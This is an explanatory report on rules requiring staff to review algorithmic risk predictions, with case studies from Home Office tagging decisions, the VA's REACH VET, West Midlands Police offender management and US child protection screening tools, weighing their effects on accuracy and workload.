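# Requiring Staff to Review and Give Feedback on Algorithmic Predictions: Effects on Accuracy and Workload

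## What it means to require staff to review a prediction

Mandatory review is a rule that a person must look at an automated prediction before anyone acts on it. Police forces, child protection agencies, courts and hospitals apply such rules to tools that score people by risk. Many also ask staff for feedback, which is anything staff record about a prediction, such as a click on "agree" or "disagree", a confirmation or dismissal, or a written reason. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the usual justification as quality control, with a person catching mistaken or biased predictions before they affect a decision. Review takes staff time, and people may complete the step without examining the case.

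UK Home Office caseworkers have had to review an automated recommendation when deciding whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the London campaign group Privacy International, describes the process using Home Office training materials and policy. The caseworker first gathers the person's record of uncharged batteries, attempts to tamper with the strap, illnesses and offences in a Word document, then types an identification number into a review form. The form fills in the name, the sentence and an automatic harm score, which sets a minimum period on the tag. A score in the second-highest of five tiers normally means twelve months on the ankle tag and thirty more with a handheld tracker. After further questions about health and compliance, the tool returns green (move to the handheld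 tracker) or red (keep the ankle tag). It cannot recommend an end to tracking. The caseworker accepts or rejects the result. For a move to the handheld tracker, the tool also supplies a justification written in the first person ("I have decided it is proportionate").

The Home Office says it dropped this tool in August 2023 for lack of evidence that the tool made the work more efficient, but in a May 2024 letter it still described a support tool as being in use.

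### Four duties

A review requirement can include four separate duties. The caseworker must look at the score, make the decision rather than leave it to the tool, and record whether they agree with the score. Some systems also require the caseworker to give reasons.

Agencies combine these duties in different ways. The Home Office's sister tool, IPIC, recommends people for steps such as preparation for removal from the country. Privacy International reports that staff must accept or reject every recommendation, but need to give a reason only when they reject one. In the United States, the veterans' health service has a programme called REACH VET, which each month flags patients at high statistical risk of suicide. (To flag a case is to mark it as high risk or as needing attention.) According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-REACH VET Updates Install Guide* (2023), a clinician must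 review each newly flagged patient's record, re-evaluate the care, consider improvements and contact the patient. The note template has entries for a safety plan, a voicemail, a letter sent and "no changes indicated". Such a note is good evidence that somebody acted, but weak evidence of whether the clinician thought the score was right.

Staff can also make a decision without reviewing the case. Fourteen of the 41 policies Green surveyed rely mainly on the promise that staff keep their discretion, which leaves open whether anyone reads the file before using that discretion.

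### Two aims

An agency may require review so that staff catch the tool's errors before they harm anyone. It may also want data for improving the tool later. The IPIC training materials give this second aim, saying that staff explain rejections "to assist in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking hiring systems against the European Union's AI Act, also separates the two aims. It asks whether staff can override an output, how the organisation logs overrides, and whether human evaluations are used to update the system, since an employer could allow and log every override without using any of them.

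A review requirement can have purposes other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles for the human that include bearing accountability, protecting dignity and adding friction to a process. A rule can serve all of these purposes without making any prediction more accurate.

Correction and learning require different review designs. For correction, reviewers should have all the available information and spend most of their time where a mistake would do most harm. Reviews done this way are less useful for learning, because someone who has already seen the score no longer gives an independent opinion, and flagged cases contain no information about the cases the tool left alone. Learning requires blind review, in which staff record a judgement before seeing the prediction, on a random sample that includes unflagged cases. Much of that effort goes to cases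 nobody was worried about. Even with blind review, the agency still has to find out what eventually happened, which is impossible for some decisions.

The IPIC form serves both aims rather poorly. To reject a recommendation, a caseworker must choose from a menu and, for some types of case, update other databases. Accepting one requires no explanation, which makes busy staff more likely to accept. The developers receive explanations only for rejections, so an acceptance could reflect either careful agreement or a reflex. Privacy International argues that "design nudges" of this kind encourage staff to accept with little scrutiny. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that a member of staff considers each recommendation and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Both accounts can be true, because a form can encourage acceptance even without targets.

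### Measuring the tool

How much reviewers need to correct depends on how often the tool errs and in which direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) recomputed REACH VET scores for five months of 2018. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores. The table shows an average month, and a true case is any patient who attempted suicide or died by suicide in the next 30 days.

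| | True case | Not a true case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 325 | 5,951 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 1,911 | 6,268,922 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 2,236 | 6,274,873 | 6,277,109 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 325 of 6,276, or 5.2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 325 of 2,236, or 14.5%. Specificity is the share of non-true cases that the tool leaves unflagged, here 99.9%. The base rate is the share of all scored cases that are true cases, here about 1 in 2,800.

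The tool has a specificity of 99.9% but a precision of 5% because the base rate is low. It wrongly flags only about one in a thousand patients who are not true cases, but there are more than six million such patients, so false flags far outnumber the 325 true ones. A flag is still informative, since a flagged patient was about 170 times as likely as an unflagged one to attempt or die by suicide. The tool does far worse on deaths alone. Three or four of the roughly 179 deaths a month occurred in the flagged group, and precision was 0.05%.

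Even careful review of the flagged list cannot help the 1,911 people who were never on it. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* linked the programme to a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, so a few of the flags counted as false may mark people whom extra care kept from attempting suicide. Harris and colleagues judge that effect too small to change their results much.

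### When overrides help

An override is a decision by staff that departs from what the tool recommends. Each override either repairs an error or creates one. Review therefore improves decisions only if the correct overrides outnumber the harmful ones, once each is weighted by what the mistake costs:

net gain = (false flags dismissed × cost of acting on a false flag) − (true cases dismissed × cost of missing a true case)

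Suppose a tool produces 1,000 flags with a precision of 20%, so 200 are true and 800 are false. A reviewer dismisses half of the false flags and, by mistake, a fifth of the true ones, making 400 correct overrides and 40 harmful ones. If missing a true case is five times as harmful as acting on a false flag, the harmful overrides do as much harm as acting on 200 false flags, and review is worthwhile because it avoids acting on 400. If a miss is twenty times as harmful, as it might be when a child is left in danger, the harmful overrides do as much harm as acting on 800 false flags, and the agency would do better to act on every flag.

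If the same reviewer used a better tool, with a precision of 80%, he or she would dismiss 100 of the 200 false flags and 160 of the 800 true ones. Review would now make decisions worse even if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, because it would introduce 60 more errors than it corrected. This happens with no change in the reviewer's skill, because the better tool produces fewer false flags to catch and more true ones that the reviewer can wrongly dismiss.

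Green concludes from the research that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that people typically make poor decisions about when and how to depart from it. A person using a tool may therefore predict more accurately than the person alone but less accurately than the tool alone. Green also cites an exception, a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of its algorithm's errors.

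Reviewers may also spot an error but fail to fix it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food assistance payments, assumed that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When the simulation combined AI flags with ordinary review, failed corrections did more damage than errors the AI didn't flag, because flagged cases were not checked again, while unflagged cases could still come up for an ordinary check.

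### Counting the hours

The effect on workload comes down to a short sum:

extra time = (flags × minutes per review) + recording time + follow-up work − time saved elsewhere

Reviewing 1,000 flags at six minutes each takes 100 hours. Suppose that recording a response adds one minute per flag, or about 17 hours. Suppose also that precision is 20% and that the reviewer described above dismisses 440 flags and upholds 560. If each upheld flag leads to half an hour of calls and visits, follow-up takes 280 hours, which brings the total to about 397. If the tool saves staff 150 hours of searching through records by hand, the net increase in workload is about 247 hours, more than six weeks of one person's working time.

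Follow-up takes the most time here, much more than reading. Whether the review saves time depends on what the office would have done otherwise. An office that would have followed up all 1,000 flags without reading them would have spent 500 hours, so the same review saves it about 100 hours. The reading time per true case depends on precision. At 20% precision, the 1,000 flags include 200 true cases, so the 100 hours of reading come to half an hour per true case. At REACH VET's 5.2%, they include 52, and the reading comes to nearly two hours per true case. The Home Office's stated reason for dropping its tagging tool suggests that agencies should measure any time saved elsewhere before they count on it.

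The calculation also assumes that the office has enough staff hours. If it has only 50 hours, staff must either halve the time per case or leave half the flags unread. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds capacity. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

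### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Green divides it into omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the tool raised no flag, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Alert fatigue is a decline in staff's attention to alerts (the usual hospital term for flags) after they have seen many, especially false ones. Staff can learn from experience to ignore alerts. When precision is 5%, someone who dismisses every alert unread is right 95 times in 100 but misses the five patients the system was bought to identify.

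The studies Green cites show that people disregard accurate recommendations as well as rely on inaccurate ones (automation bias). Warning staff not to trust the tool too much may therefore just replace one error with the other.

Box-ticking, or rubber-stamping, means completing a required review or form without examining the case. Regulators do not count it as review. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the European position that a decision is still automated if a person routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the result. Laziness is one possible cause of box-ticking, but a conscientious reviewer who lacks the authority to change the outcome will also end up doing it. Faas and colleagues take from earlier work four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge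 to recognise a problem, self-control (which a tired reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly.

A low override rate is, on its own, weak evidence that staff are approving recommendations without checking them. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides those 30, a rate of 3%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same rate, but catches only about one error and rejects about 29 correct recommendations. The override rate also leaves out some corrections. The Home Office caseworker checks the details on the form before the tool calculates anything, so a mistake corrected at that stage is not counted as an override.

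*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development and testing, suggests gathering better evidence by comparing the override rate with the tool's measured error rate, and by planting known errors in the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That is a fair inference over thousands of cases, but if the error rate is 1%, there is a 60% chance that the tool makes no mistakes in fifty cases, so even a careful reviewer would have nothing to override.

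## Police offender managers in the West Midlands

Offender managers at West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, are officers who supervise people with a record of offending and try to stop them reoffending. In October 2021, two of the force's local units, Dudley and Birmingham West, began testing a dashboard that ranks these people by harm. Offender managers in the trial had to use the dashboard alongside their existing data systems (Babuta, 2022, *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score*).

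The dashboard contained two tools, both built by the force's own Data Analytics Lab. The first, a harm score, combines the recency, frequency and severity of a person's past offences with drug misuse and police intelligence (hence "RFSDi"), and puts the person in a band from "low" to "super high". The second, a machine learning model, estimates the probability that someone in a lower band will move into the high or super-high band within two years. Both tools covered only people whom the police had charged or formally dealt with in another way, such as a caution, and excluded people who were only suspects.

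Officers had to do their own risk assessment before deciding whether to manage someone. Neither Babuta nor the force describes any duty to record whether they agreed with a score, so officers had to review cases but not give formal feedback.

According to the West Midlands Police Data Analytics Lab's *Internal Evaluation of the RFSDi Harm Score* (2022), the dashboard covered 97,643 people in the two areas. Just over 80% were in the low band, but more than 5,000 were in the top three. The units had 39 constables to manage those in the top three, or about 130 people per constable, not counting constables who handle sex offenders. In 2019, the force's lead for offender management told a meeting that a typical caseload was between one and 20. She added that the force was managing about 6,000 offenders, while the model generated roughly 48,000. The meeting is minuted in *Ethics Committee* (2019),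 from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force.

The lab treats this gap as the reason for the score, since nobody can assess 5,000 people in depth. But a ranking saves time only if officers trust it enough to start at the top.

### What the officers thought

Babuta interviewed 15 people in January 2022, including constables, sergeants, inspectors and data scientists, and received 11 replies to a survey of the officers in the trial. None of the nine constables and sergeants who replied found the harm score or the predictive model useful, thought the dashboard was better than the system it replaced, or used the score regularly. The two inspectors who replied found both the score and the model useful. The sample is small, but the lab later counted only 15 officers with access to the dashboard, so the replies probably cover most of its users.

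One constable found 900 high scorers in their area and told Babuta, "I'm not going to go through all of them, it's too time-consuming." A constable also complained that one person's record took three to five minutes to load. At that speed, opening 900 records would take 45 to 75 hours, not counting any checks in other systems. Officers could filter the list by broad categories such as "acquisitive" crime, but could not separate burglars from shoplifters. Some of the people near the top of the list were already in prison.

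Officers also complained about people missing from the list. A sergeant said that none of the offenders the team managed had appeared in the high bands when the trial began. Babuta warns that these complaints rest on the officers' judgement, with no independent check on whether the tool or the officer was right. But low charge rates make the complaint plausible. The lab reports that only about 7% of residential burglaries and 9% of robberies that year had led to a charge or another formal outcome. One interviewee described a young suspect with 18 open investigations who did not show up in the harm score.

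The inspectors had helped to develop the dashboard, which may explain some of their enthusiasm. They also used it to check whether the unit was managing the right group overall, whereas constables have to decide about one person at a time, so a wrong score wastes their time. Inspectors said the score had picked out a group of offenders under 25, most of whom nobody was managing, and had helped them remove lower-risk people from supervision. Babuta thought the score's greatest strength was finding overlooked people, but concluded that the evidence did not support wider use.

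The force's own evaluation was more favourable. A member of the lab who had not worked on the tools interviewed two inspectors and three sergeants, and all five saw some benefit. The lab acknowledges that the selection was weak: managers supplied the names, the only constable on the list did not respond, and officers may speak differently to a colleague of the developers. Still, the interviewees gave specific examples. Dudley officers learned from the score about a man who lived in their area but had committed 15 car-key burglaries elsewhere. Another high-ranking offender had escaped attention because their case had not yet been through court.

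Staff made these finds in addition to their usual work. All five interviewees checked other systems and consulted colleagues before deciding on anyone, and one reported "a lot of double checking to do" because of a lack of confidence in the tool. Another said the tool had not speeded up the work, because referrals still came from youth services and neighbourhood teams, but that it helped justify accepting or refusing them. A third checked a list of 70 high-scoring children and found that the unit already managed half of them and knew about most of the rest.

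The requirement did not produce steady use either. About seven of the 15 officers with access opened the dashboard each month from May to August 2022, and 12 did in September. Those who opened it averaged four or five sessions a month. One sergeant told Babuta that officers put up with the system because "we have to use it and we have to make it work." Neither evaluation timed the work or compared decisions made with and without the dashboard, so they cannot show whether the requirement improved decisions.

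### Precision in testing and in use

The lab tested the predictive model before the trial and checked it again while it was in use, treating a probability of at least 0.6 as a prediction of high harm.

| What the lab measured | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.997 | 0.96 |
| In use, September 2021 to April 2022: everyone classed as high harm | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
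| October 2021 predictions: people who newly became high harm in the next two months | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.005 |
| Early tests of a rebuilt model | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell from 96% in testing to 38% in use. The lab commented that most of the other measures had stayed similar, but specificity fell from 0.997 to 0.93, which raised the number of false flags from 3 to 70 for every 1,000 people who are not high harm. Such people make up the great majority of those scored, so this change accounts for most of the fall in precision.

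Even the 38% figure overstates the model's usefulness, because it includes people who had already reached the high-harm level and whom the harm score would have shown anyway. The model was meant to find people before they reached that level. For that task, the lab reported a precision of 0.005, or one correct flag in 200.

The lab did not publish the number of flags behind this figure, but its other results allow an estimate. In the period it checked, 345 people became high harm, and the model had flagged 56% of them:

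correct flags = 345 × 0.56 ≈ 193

all flags = 193 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 38,600

About 190 of roughly 39,000 flags were correct. The total is approximate because the lab rounded precision to one significant figure, 0.005. The true value could be anywhere between 0.0045 and 0.0055, so the number of flags could be between about 35,000 and 43,000.

These flags must have covered the whole force. A specificity of 0.89 means that the model wrongly flagged 11% of the people who did not become high harm. That rate would produce fewer than 11,000 false flags in the two trial areas. The West Midlands Police Data Analytics Lab's *Update for RFSDi Harm Score* (2024) reports roughly 332,000 offenders across the force. The same rate would produce about 36,500 false flags among them, which is consistent with a total of 39,000 flags. The 39 constables therefore did not have 39,000 names to review.

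The flags were somewhat informative. On these figures, about one in 200 flagged people became high harm within two months, compared with about one in 1,900 of the others. The overall accuracy of 0.89 is much less informative, since a model that flagged nobody would have scored 0.999.

The model forecasts two years ahead, but this comparison covers only two months of outcomes. Someone flagged in October 2021 who became high harm in 2023 would have been predicted correctly, but counts here as a false flag. The precision of 0.005 is therefore too low as an estimate of the model's two-year precision. If people had kept becoming high harm at the same pace, there would have been about 4,100 of them after two years, and even if the model had flagged every one, its precision would have been only about 11%. The pace may not have been constant. The number of people classed as high harm jumped in January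 2022, for reasons the lab could not fully explain, and the lab left the later months out of this comparison. Still, the early outcomes give little support for anything close to the original 96%.

The rebuilt model's 98% warrants the same caution, because the first model also did well until officers started using it. Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, suggest that if precision stayed low while specificity stayed high, the force should perhaps use the model only to identify people unlikely to move into serious offending. Even that use seems to have modest value, based on the two-month figures. About one in 1,000 of the people scored became high harm, so an officer could already assume that almost anyone was unlikely to, and the model did not flag about 150 of the 345 who did.

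### Feedback and the record of decisions

Babuta recommended adding a section to the dashboard where officers could comment and suggest improvements, and holding monthly meetings with the developers. The lab replied to a draft of his report that users could not enter feedback in Qlik, the software behind the dashboard, and that it would agree a feedback process with the leaders of offender management. It did not address monthly meetings, but the draft wording it quoted did not mention them. In June 2024 the lab was still working on "options for providing feedback" for all its dashboards.

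In response to informal feedback, the developers had already split names into forename and surname to make searching easier, refreshed the data weekly instead of monthly, and moved the refresh to a day that suited officers' meetings. The feedback did not lead them to change either tool's calculations. Such comments can make a dashboard easier to use, but they do not show which predictions were wrong.

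A second plan came closer to that. In October 2022 inspectors and sergeants from across the force agreed that local meetings should record which offenders the units recommended to neighbourhood teams and whether the teams accepted them. The units would use the predictive model to suggest people, probably two or three. Officers would also enter the scores in each person's management plan, as part of the reasons for selecting or deselecting that person, and note any action they took. The lab described these records as a possible starting point for evaluating the model.

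Such records would have shown how often officers departed from the tool, and why. Like feedback data in general, they would have contained little about people whom nobody considered. It is also unclear whether officers ever kept them, since in June 2024 the lab was still describing what the plans could offer "if" officers used them this way.

### The ethics committee and the end of the model

The commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019, and it examined the project from the start. The committee only advises, and the chief constable and the commissioner make the decisions. At the July 2019 meeting, members worried that offender managers would defer to the model, and they asked for an eventual randomised controlled trial. In 2022, Babuta found that constables and sergeants mostly did not use the tools, rather than showing this kind of automation bias.

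The committee considered both evaluations in November 2022. Babuta had advised more research before any wider use, but the force wanted to redesign the dashboard, add suspects to the harm score and offer it to every local unit. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2023), members were uneasy about including suspects and asked for more detailed proposals. Oswald, who chairs the committee, and her colleagues found that the minutes of that meeting and later ones record no comment on the fall in precision.

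The debate about including suspects continued into 2024. Doing so would raise the number of people scored from about 332,000 to 854,300, although the lab said a smaller proportion would have high scores. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2024) records that members asked for a safeguard against selecting anyone on suspect data alone, and asked the force to consider whether caseloads would rise. Two members said they could not approve the project.

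Later committee papers raise similar doubts about staff review of other tools. One model predicts whether people involved in stalking or harassment will go on to commit serious crimes. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee recommendations* (2023), members questioned whether staff at a specialist stalking clinic would consistently spot its inaccurate results. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2025) reports that by December 2024 the lab put the model's precision at 0.54, and that the committee told the lab to return after a structured evaluation, once it had gathered enough feedback. Three months later the committee, by then renamed a panel, discussed software that merges duplicate records of the same person. Officers can see which records the software has merged, but the force conceded in the West Midlands Police and Crime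 Commissioner's *Ethics Panel* (2025) that they may not have time to check them. None of these papers sets out a rule that officers must record a response to each prediction.

The predictive model for offender managers seems to be no longer in use. The lab left it out of the new dashboard that two units were due to test from June 2024, and included only the harm score. In December 2025 West Midlands Police answered a freedom of information request by listing four machine learning models in use, covering knife crime, vehicle theft, seasonal crime patterns and stalking. The list did not include the offender management model, though the force did not say it had withdrawn that model. The harm score is a formula rather than a machine learning model, so its absence from the list does not show whether offender managers were still using it.

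## Child protection hotlines in the United States

Child protection agencies in the United States receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Staff "screen in" some of these reports (usually called referrals) by sending an investigator to the family, and "screen out" the rest. A wrong screen-out can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation burdens a family and takes up an investigator's time. Several agencies now give staff a risk score to help them choose. Some only encourage staff to look at the score, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a stricter rule for the highest scores.

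### The Allegheny rule

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) watched staff use it for their paper *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, assesses the danger to the children and recommends whether to investigate. The caseworker runs the tool only after making this recommendation, then passes the report and the score to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. The caseworker's recommendation is therefore close to a blind review, but the supervisor sees the score before deciding.

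Scores run from 1 to 20. In the first version of the tool, one model estimated the probability that a child would enter foster care within two years of a screen-in. Another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again within two years of a screen-out. Each model scored every child in the referral, and staff saw only the highest score. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff saw a 15. Larger families therefore had more chances of a high score.

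A foster care score of 18 or more for any child triggered a flag labelled "mandatory screen-in". Caseworkers could not override the flag, but a supervisor could screen the family out after documenting the reasons. The flag did not always accompany a displayed score of 18 or more, because that score could come from the model for new reports. State law also required an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score.

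Where staff did have discretion, the flag covered 29.3% of children, and supervisors overrode it for 21.0% of the children it covered.

In November 2018, the county introduced a second version of the tool, which dropped data on public benefits and added birth records. It also added a "low risk protocol", which screens families out unless a supervisor overrides it, so a default now applied at both ends of the scale. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a low-risk referral alleging that a mother had withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The caseworker considered the allegation serious, found an earlier report of the same kind, and planned to go against the label.

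### Wrong scores and what staff did with them

From its launch until December 2017, the Allegheny tool produced some wrong scores because database queries returned zeros for some facts about a family when the true values were higher. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some errors moved the score across the threshold of 18, so some families were flagged by mistake and others were not flagged when they should have been.

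In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed wrong scores. They recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, excluding those in which staff had no choice.

The tool had more effect on which families staff investigated than on how many. Among families whose corrected scores called for a flag, the share screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. The share of all families screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could.

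Staff did not follow the flag blindly, however. They screened in 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of the cases that carried a flag by mistake. In other words, they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, although each override needed a supervisor's approval. (The 34% of flagged cases they screened out is higher than the 21.0% above, which comes from a longer period and a different selection of cases.)

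Staff were better at correcting for displayed scores that were too low than for those that were too high. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the others. Families who should have had a flag faced roughly the same chance of an investigation whatever score staff saw, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. When the displayed score was too high, staff clearly corrected for this only at the top of the scale.

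Green cites this as the exception to the general finding that people override algorithms poorly. It is good evidence against automation bias, but it does not show that 43% of the mistaken flags led to correct decisions or that the other 57% led to errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged errors mainly against the corrected score, which is also a prediction. A family with a corrected score of 17 might still need a visit because of what the caller said.

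The study had one check that did not depend on the score, which was whether the agency opened a case after investigating a family. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the staff's judgement about whom to investigate, but cannot show how the families they screened out would have fared.

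Staff may not have noticed the fault. Caseworkers could still open the original records, which held the correct information, so they could reach a sound decision without knowing that the score was wrong. The tool displayed only the score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing those facts might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded staff to stop checking the records. Throughout this period, supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding flags, yet the fault lasted well over a year.

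De-Arteaga and colleagues think experience may also have helped the staff work around wrong scores, because they had learned to read family records before the tool existed. The researchers could not test this, and they ask whether staff hired after the launch would do as well. If the explanation is right, an agency could lose some of the benefit of review as experienced staff leave, unless it trains new staff to assess families without a score.

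### The racial gap and the problem of accuracy

Cheng and colleagues compared what staff did between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. They assumed that the tool would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more, the range labeled "high risk" on the screen.

| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
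| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff using the tool had a gap of 9 percentage points. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 points, but the county never let it decide alone. The gap with the tool in use was only about two points narrower than in the 19 months before the launch, and other things may have changed over the same period. The tool's gap also depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 15 gives almost the largest gap of any between 10 and 20. Staff still had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off in that range.

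Staff reached this result by disagreeing with the hypothetical policy in both directions. They screened out some children whom the tool would have screened in, and these made up 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children. They also screened in some children whom the tool would have screened out, and these made up 13.1% of all Black children and 19.5% of all white children. (The paper's text gives 29.5% for the last figure, but its totals add up only with 19.5%.) In total, staff departed from the policy for more than a third of children in each group.

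To find out why, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. In another the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, a past truancy case and untreated dental problems. Several staff also considered that reports might be biased. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was unintentional.

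A smaller gap does not make the decisions more accurate. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rate of investigation may be justified for one group if its children face more danger. They found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, but that staff were instead trying to judge whether the children were safe now and whether a visit would help.

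Their measure counts a screen-in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A screen-out is correct if neither happened. But the decision can change the outcome. Suppose a child scores 19 and a supervisor screens the family out. If the child stays at home and nobody calls again within two months, the measure counts the supervisor as right and the tool as wrong. Yet an investigation might have led to foster care, which would have made the tool right. A screen-out may also make a second report more likely, which would count in the tool's favour, so the measure can err in either direction. This is a version of the selective labels problem, because the agency sees only what followed the decision it made.

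Comparisons with the period before the tool suggest a modest improvement among the families whom staff chose to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the agency accepted 21% of investigated referrals for services after the launch, up from 18%, and linked another 23% to an already open case, up from 19%. Cheng and colleagues report that an evaluation commissioned by the county (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) found higher accuracy for children screened in and possibly slightly lower accuracy for children screened out. These outcomes depend on the agency's decisions and on whether people report a family again, so evidence of harm from outside the agency would provide a better test.

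### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026) used hospital records for this purpose in *Better Together?*. They ran a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and screened in about 30% of them.

The county's tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a probability below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The tool based the score mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The trial randomly assigned households to have their scores either shown to teams or hidden from them. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

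Teams did not have to look at the score, agree with it or give a reason. Managers encouraged them to look, and teams recorded the score in 73% of the cases in which it was available, though they may have looked at it more often. In the West Midlands, where officers had to use the dashboard, only about half of those with access opened it in a typical month. Staff can evidently be persuaded to look at predictions without a requirement, and a requirement may not be the most effective way to get them to look.

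Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury (about 132 per 1,000 children, compared with 166 without the tool). This result alone is suggestive, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower with the tool, but the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance.

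For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, teams tried to see the score but could not because it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the control group, which also makes it more plausible that the tool had a real effect. The trial found no significant change in new reports, and it was too small to detect even large changes in foster care placements.

### Better decisions without following the score

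Teams did not investigate more high-scoring children, so that cannot explain these results. The rate of investigation was almost the same at every score, both with and without the tool, and the total number of investigations did not rise.

The teams nonetheless chose different children to investigate when they had the tool. The children they screened out had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the tool was available (significant only at the 10% level). The agency did not investigate these families, so the difference suggests that teams had become better at recognising which children were safe to leave alone. Among the children the teams screened in, investigators found an injury in about 11% of cases with the tool and 6% without it. The investigators did not routinely see the scores, so it is less likely that a high score led them to look harder.

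The teams' notes may help explain the benefit. With the tool, teams mentioned siblings and custody more often, by about 4 percentage points, and referred to time, such as whether a concern was new or old, more often by a similar amount. Grimon and Mills think teams could give more attention to the new allegation because the score summarised the family's history. The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, including those where the notes expressed doubt and those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes.

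A team can also have good reasons not to open an investigation for a child with a high score. The new allegation may fall below the legal threshold, or the agency may have visited recently. About 30% of the children with the highest score had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year. The score estimates the risk of foster care and does not measure how much another visit would help.

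Grimon and Mills cannot tell whether the number itself mattered, because seeing any score, high or low, might have reminded teams to think about the family's history. If so, a simple prompt might achieve part of the benefit. The trial tested access to a score together with training and encouragement to use it, and did not compare voluntary with compulsory use.

### Would forced investigation have done better?

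Grimon and Mills could not run a version of the trial in which the tool decided alone, because state law requires investigations of some low-scoring children and forbids them for some high-scoring ones. They estimated the result instead. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the tool would investigate the top 30%, which matched the teams' overall rate. They then dealt with the children in four groups:

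- If the teams and the tool would both investigate, they used the harm that actually followed.
- If both would screen the child out, they again used the harm that followed.
- If only the teams had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
- If only the tool would investigate, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm that followed.

For the last group, the calculation was:

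estimated harm = the larger of (observed harm − assumed benefit) and the lowest possible harm

The harm index is lowest for a child with none of the relevant hospital visits. Grimon and Mills tried a range of benefits, but each time assumed that harm would fall by the same amount for every child in the group, though never below that minimum. Their assumption about children whom only the teams had investigated favours the tool, because it treats those investigations as having done no good.

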